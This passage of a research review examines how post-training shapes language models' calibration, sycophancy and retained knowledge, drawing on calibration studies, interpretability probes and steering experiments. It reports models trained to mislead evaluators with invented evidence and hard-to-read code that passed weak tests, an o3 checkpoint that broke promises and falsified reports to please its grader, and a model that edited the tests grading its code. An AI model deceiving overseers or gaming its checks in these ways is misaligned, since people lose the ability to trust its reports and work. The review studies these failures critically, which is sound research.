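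*DiCal* (2026) and *SupportCal* (2026) use the base model only as a reference for correcting the tuned model's confidence, so they don't need an answer key. This approach is harder to apply when the two models choose different answers. *SupportCal* found that including some of these disagreements improved calibration, but including nearly all of them helped less.

### Confident errors and a drop in accuracy

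Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, offer the strongest evidence here that models lose knowledge in tuning. They asked five pairs of base and tuned models about 22,000 factual questions, many on obscure subjects. Tuning lowered accuracy in every pair, by 8 to 11 percentage points. The tuned models also gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a probability of at least 95%.

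The tuned models also gave many more right answers with at least 95% confidence, so the share of answers at that level that were wrong is more informative. It rose from 4% in the base model to 25% in the tuned one for Mistral 7B, and from 3% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. Trusting only answers with that much confidence would therefore have worked well only with the base models.

Huang and colleagues asked the tuned models the same questions ten times with some randomness, and 68% of the confident errors recurred, so repeating a question is a poor way to catch them.

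Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights, because it persisted when they removed the chat format and gave the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. Their own counts support this only weakly:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
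| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

With the plain prompt, about half of Mistral's increase remained, compared with about a third of Qwen's and 15% of Llama's. Much of the overconfidence in Qwen and Llama seems to depend on the assistant's usual setting, as Sanz-Guerrero's result would suggest.

The fall in accuracy, like InstructGPT's lower test scores, is ambiguous, because the tuned models may only have changed how they answer. But a drop this large in all five pairs is a reason to doubt that post-training leaves every rarely mentioned fact easy to retrieve.

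### Why rewards favor confidence

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference training, which they say tends to exaggerate preferences. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, and 60% of evaluators prefer the first. A model that reflected the evaluators would give the first answer a probability of 60%. But under the reweighting formula for preference training, with a $\beta$ of 10, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field, with correct answers, cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%.

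Huang and colleagues address the same problem during preference training. They changed DPO to limit how far it can raise the preferred answer above the rejected one when the model is unsure. The change reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

The reward can also favor confident wording directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the answer was bad. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested phrases instead of numbers. One public reward model gave plain statements an average of 4.0, statements with an expression of certainty 0.8, and hedged statements −1.9. This model favored statements that didn't mention confidence, and people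 relied on such statements 86% of the time, almost as often as on emphatic ones.

Leng and colleagues' training results are less clear than their summary, in which they describe ordinary RLHF as worsening calibration. For Llama 3 8B, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. A model that always claims near certainty will look better calibrated as it gets more answers right, even if it is no better at recognizing its mistakes.

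Their two repairs reward confidence only in good answers. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that evaluators chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. If $\hat r$ is the score of an answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

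$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. On a test of common sense, this version of Llama had an expected calibration error of 0.05, compared with 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, with about the same accuracy. But both methods train the model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, without using an answer key, so they help only to the extent that the reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones.

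Rewarding accuracy can also encourage bluffing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Kalai and colleagues, who note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that is 10% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

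### When approval rises and accuracy does not

The calibration studies mostly compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of evaluators' mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on different rewards and had people judge their outputs under time pressure.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

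For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators tended to write a few easy tests.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
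|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After one version of the training, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

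The trained models had become more persuasive. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's clearer program passed 58% of the full set but failed the first test its evaluator tried.

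When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The models could evidently have learned to do the tasks better, so the flawed rewards were a large part of the problem. Similarly, a doctor whose patients grade the explanation might learn to explain a mistaken diagnosis more convincingly.

The evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time on the reading task before RLHF, so their judgments were an unusually weak signal. People with more time or expertise might have rewarded better answers. The models were also small by current standards. The programming reward came from an automatic check that covered too little, so Wen and colleagues' result applies to carelessly made answer keys as well as to human approval.

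### Approval as a release test

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a company can miss this kind of failure. Before release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, and the results suggested they liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly" off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. By the Sunday after the launch, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should.

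OpenAI had therefore used user approval twice, as a new reward in training and as a reason for release. If users like being agreed with, their approval can't reveal that training on it has made the model too agreeable. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The episode is weak evidence about causes because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model handled fresh data and memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI also published no figures on how accurate the flattering answers were. Still, given the quick fix through the system prompt, the model seems more likely to have distorted its reports or changed its aim than to have lost knowledge. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when user tests look good.

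### Following the grader

When the reward matches what developers want, a model that does what they want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a reward. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader, the automatic system that scores their work in training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, about a fictional world. In one version, the grader rewards code with double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. In the other, the preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each version with the same next-token loss as pretraining, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second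 does, the grader's influence is

$$\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the grader's preference outweighs the leadership's. The researchers applied this measure to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They tested three aspects of coding style and compared the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to all three. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed comparatively little.

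They then repeated the test, this time measuring honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 24% if they had described one that rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

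This is the clearest case of a changed aim. The late checkpoint could keep its promise, and did so 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. Ignorance doesn't explain the broken promises either. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the model's written reasoning describes its plan as "explicit deception" before the model carries it out.

The documents describe an automatic code grader, so no human approval was involved. A model can't flatter an answer key, but training against one can still teach it to look for whatever scores well. Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded its code. The grader's influence on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

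Højmark and colleagues studied a single o3 run, mostly with short coding tasks. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. No one has used this method to test whether training on human ratings produces the same dependence on what raters want, though the researchers suggest that chat models may be most sensitive to rewards in conversation.

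### The "polite liar"

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF teaches models to sound confident without justification, because human raters prefer complete, assured answers to hesitant ones. In one example, a chatbot gives the exact time in Tokyo and admits only when challenged that it has no access to a clock. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Despite the paper's title, DeVilling accuses models of this indifference rather than of lying, which would require keeping track of the truth in order to hide it.

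DeVilling's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, and the evidence supports some parts of it better than others. *Relying on the Unreliable* and Leng and colleagues both found that reward models penalize hedging, as DeVilling claims. But his claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong, because OpenAI includes correctness among its reward signals, and Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored corrections higher than agreement on most prompts. Approval tends to match the truth when evaluators can check an answer and to diverge from it when they can't, as in the three-minute reading task.

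DeVilling also separates calibration from honest communication. A model might give 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and get 35 right, yet state every one as plain fact. It would be perfectly calibrated but still mislead its users. DeVilling calls such a model "internally well-calibrated but externally overconfident". In practice, tuning often inflates the probabilities as well as the wording. The success of temperature adjustments suggests a milder version of the claim, that many tuned models still have the information they need to hedge sensibly but don't use it.

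RLHF is also not the only cause of these problems. Benchmarks that penalize "I don't know" encourage guessing, and the chat format alone raises stated confidence. The late o3 checkpoint comes closest in these experiments to Frankfurt's indifference to truth. Its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, and its training had nothing to do with politeness.

DeVilling proposes rewarding "I don't know" when the evidence is weak, and judging answers by whether their confidence matches the evidence for them. This would help a model that has the knowledge but overstates it, though it can't restore a fact the model has lost. A model that follows its grader would also learn to hedge wherever hedging scores well, so its "probably" would be informative only if the grader could tell which answers were doubtful.

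## Evidence from inside the network

When a user talks a chatbot out of a correct answer about antibiotics, the chatbot's weights don't change. It will usually give the correct answer again if asked a neutral question in a new conversation, so the knowledge is still there. In the first conversation, the model may have worked out the right answer and then given another, like the doctor who prescribes antibiotics knowing that they won't help. Or the user's claim may have changed what the model worked out, as a colleague's opinion can change a doctor's mind. The user would see the same reply either way, so researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token.

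### Probes and steering directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads information from activations. Suppose researchers record one layer's activations, $h$, while a model reads thousands of statements labeled true or false. The probe learns a list of weights, $w$, and a constant, $b$, that turn $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot h+b))}$$

If the probe also works on new subjects, the activations contain information about truth that a weighted sum can pick out. But the model may not use this information, just as a doctor may never look at a test result in a patient's file. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example because the false statements in its training set contain rarer words.

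A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. They often calculate it by subtracting the average activations in one kind of case from those in another:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{agrees}}-\bar h_{\text{corrects}},\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model agree more, and a negative one less. If both happen, and a random direction of the same size has little effect, then the direction can influence behavior. The model may still not rely on that direction normally, since a strong enough intervention can produce a behavior through an unusual mechanism.

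### What post-training leaves in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their tuned versions. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it pairs of true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false sentence, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the true sentence, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". They repeated this at every layer and token to map which activations affected the answer.

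The maps for base and tuned Llama correlated at about 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. This is weaker evidence of retention than it seems, because the effects were concentrated at the city, the country and the last token, which almost any model would need to process in such a sentence. Transplanting activations between the models was more informative. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model could still use the base model's way of representing a fact, and had also developed new ways that the base model could not use.

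The finished model also kept the base model's representation of truth. A probe trained only on the base Llama's activations classified statements as true or false from the finished model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, at most 2.3 percentage points below a probe trained on the finished model. Steering the finished model with the base model's truth direction changed its true-or-false judgments about as effectively as steering it with its own.

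Refusal was different. The finished Llama's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues also examined "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's confidence without changing its preferred token. Tuning left these largely unchanged, so they don't explain why tuned models are overconfident.

These results support the retention claim for simple, well-known facts. The tests did not cover the obscure facts on which Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall after tuning, or cases where a user insists on a false claim, such as that Seattle is in France.

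### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

A model can also fail to express knowledge when nobody is pressuring it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

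$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's activations.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Ranking by the probability of producing each answer got three pairs right, asking Gemma to check each answer got five, and the probe got all eight.

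Across the three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best outside measure, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling, which researchers use to find a base model's hidden abilities in mathematics, would have missed these facts.

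Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, as when a doctor can't recall a drug's name but recognizes it in a list.

The experiments covered only tuned models, so the gap may have arisen during pretraining. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so it may have learned general signs of a plausible answer. But because it had to rank rival answers to the same question, it could not succeed just by detecting which questions were hard for the model.

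### When a physician endorses the wrong answer

The comparison to a tactful doctor would fit better if the model's hidden knowledge remained readable inside the network while the model was deferring to someone. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three tuned models questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a hint that a particular person favored a wrong answer. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student lowered accuracy much less.

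The researchers trained probes to identify the letter of the correct answer from Gemma's activations on questions without a hint, then tested them on questions with one. When a physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. When Gemma kept its answer, the probes still worked. Hints from less authoritative sources reduced the probes' accuracy less. Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge.

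That conclusion is too strong. Without a hint, the correct letter is usually also the letter the model is about to choose, so the probes may have learned to detect the model's choice. Such a probe would predict the physician's letter whenever the model switched to it, which would explain why its accuracy fell well below the 25% expected from guessing. The result shows that the late layers encoded a different answer, but not that the medical knowledge had disappeared from the rest of the network.

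Their causal test supports this narrower interpretation. For each question, they calculated the difference that the physician's hint made to the activations at the last token, then added it to the activations without a hint:

$$h_{\text{no hint}}+(h_{\text{physician}}-h_{\text{no hint}})=h_{\text{physician}}$$

This copies the hinted state into the unhinted run. Copying it reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers, so by that layer the last token's activations largely determined the answer. Adding the average difference across all questions did no better than adding a random direction, so the researchers had not found a general signal to trust physicians.

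The models' written reasoning contains examples of both explanations. In one question, a diabetic patient has gone three days without insulin. Gemma reasoned correctly, with and without the physician's hint, that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate. But after the hint it contradicted this reasoning and chose the physician's option, which lists high bicarbonate. In another question, a newborn's diapers smell of caramel. Without a hint, Qwen recognized maple syrup urine disease. With one, it changed the diagnosis to phenylketonuria, a different disorder, to fit the treatment the physician favored, and chose that treatment. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

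### Where the representation of deference comes from

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for sycophancy in 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Early checkpoints can't follow chat instructions, so the researchers had them continue descriptions of a character who either agrees with everyone or does the opposite. For each checkpoint, they used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of character as the sycophancy direction.

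A usable direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining but kept changing. The earliest directions for the traits studied had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means identical. Sycophancy directions from early checkpoints could still make the finished assistant more sycophantic. The main findings also held for Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Yang and colleagues scored training text with a similar direction and reached the same conclusions whether they took the direction from base models or finished ones.

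A model can portray a flatterer without being one. Novels and forums contain many flatterers, and predicting their next words requires some representation of how they behave. A medical student likewise learns what a people-pleasing doctor is like without becoming one. The steering results also don't match how often the model defers to users. Steering with the sycophancy direction had less effect on Olmo 3 after DPO, but Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 give way more often when users objected.

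Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied answers changed by misleading cues, rather than characters. They tested base and tuned models from five families on questions with cues such as a user's wrong suggestion, an irrelevant fact or examples with wrong answers. Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues, which left too few changed answers to train a probe on. They therefore divided the questions by whether the tuned model had followed the cue, and trained a probe on the base model's activations to tell the two groups apart.

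The table shows averages for those four families. Each score is the probability that the probe rates a random question where the tuned model gave way higher than a random question where it held firm, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column is a control for question difficulty, since tuned models may give way more often on hard questions.

| Cue | Tuned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
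|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens these signals three- to fivefold and changes their direction. The size of the increase is uncertain because they compared the tuned models with random directions but the base models with the harder control, and because they used the base models' activations to predict when a different model would give way. The base models already had a clear signal for the user's suggestion, the cue closest to sycophancy.

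In OLMo 2, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model followed the cues on 5.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and the SFT model on 57.7%. Qwen2.5 was the only family whose base model often followed the cues. Earlier Qwen assistants had filtered and written some of its pretraining data, which may have contributed, though the researchers could not test this.

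Yao and colleagues found more deference in base models when a claim came with the question. Their disagreement with Gupta and colleagues may be partly due to format, because Yao's group gave base models a plain document, while Gupta's group gave them the same prompts as the assistants. Pretraining seems to give a model a representation of flattery and some sensitivity to other people's claims, while post-training largely determines how much those claims affect its answer.

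### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

The gap between reading and using information is clearest in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then objected to each answer with a remark like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on three parts of the network: the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, which carries a running total from layer to layer.

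In Gemma, probes could tell sycophantic replies from firm ones with up to 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the feed-forward layers. If the model relied on what those probes had found, pushing its activations the other way should have made it firmer. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned:

| Change to the model | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---:|---:|
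| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt telling it to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering along the probes' directions helped little outside the attention heads. It left Gemma slightly more likely to abandon correct answers than no steering, and it helped Llama less than steering the heads in a random direction did. The sycophantic replies often contained apologies, so the probes outside the heads may simply have detected that wording. The effective heads, mostly in the middle layers, attended especially to the user's objection and the model's own apology. Steering them halved the rate at which Llama abandoned correct answers but helped Gemma less. On a second set of questions,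 a simple prompt helped Llama about as much as steering did.

This experiment seems to have tested finished assistants, although Yao and colleagues cite it as evidence about pretrained base models. Its tables use "base" to mean a model without steering, and the apologetic replies look like those of finished assistants. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly resist a bare objection.

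Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier research. Steering toward truthfulness made Gemma's first and second answers more accurate, but Gemma abandoned correct answers as often as before. Steering against sycophancy made Gemma do this less often, with little effect on the accuracy of its first answers. At least in Gemma, getting a fact right and sticking to it under pressure seem to depend on partly separate processes, as one would expect from the comparison with a tactful doctor.

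A stricter causal test removes parts of the network and checks what stops working. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, a different paper from Shapira's study of reward models, collected examples in which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave in to a user. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on those sycophantic replies, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

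$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then took the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. Both models gave sycophantic replies less often, even on new questions and with new wording, and their general abilities were almost unchanged.

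But the models also became less willing to accept information from experts, reference works and search tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights. Deference to users therefore seems to depend partly on the same weights as the useful ability to learn from a prompt.

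### Tact or a changed mind

A doctor who tells a patient something out of tact will tell a colleague something different. Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar difference in four commercial models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, plus Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim influenced the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

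This counts against the idea that the models privately reached the right answer and hid it to please the user. The models also followed a wrong claim more often when it came from a credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. Models that resisted users tended to resist good evidence too. Given a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from reliable sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

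One weakness of the private-grader test is that the researchers told the models in both conditions that only factual accuracy would affect their score, which may have removed much of the reason to flatter. A habit learned from approval could also persist without an audience, as when Tetlock and colleagues' participants leaned toward their expected listener even in confidential notes.

Steering can recover some of the lost answers, but it can't show what the model had concluded when it changed its answer. Gupta and colleagues subtracted each cue's direction and restored 7% to 20% of the answers that the cues had changed, compared with under 5% for a random direction, while keeping at least 90% of the answers that had stayed correct. The models evidently still had the knowledge needed for the restored answers. But the subtraction may have worked by weakening the cue's influence before the model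 reached a conclusion, just as a doctor might return to an earlier diagnosis after learning that a colleague's opinion was worthless.

On factual questions, most of this evidence fits a change in the model's judgment better than deliberate tact. But Gemma's answer about the diabetic patient shows that a model can reason correctly and still choose the answer an authority wants. Flattery about a user's work or conduct may work differently. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that it shares a mechanism with deference on facts, so a model that doesn't defer to users about antibiotics may still overpraise their business plans.
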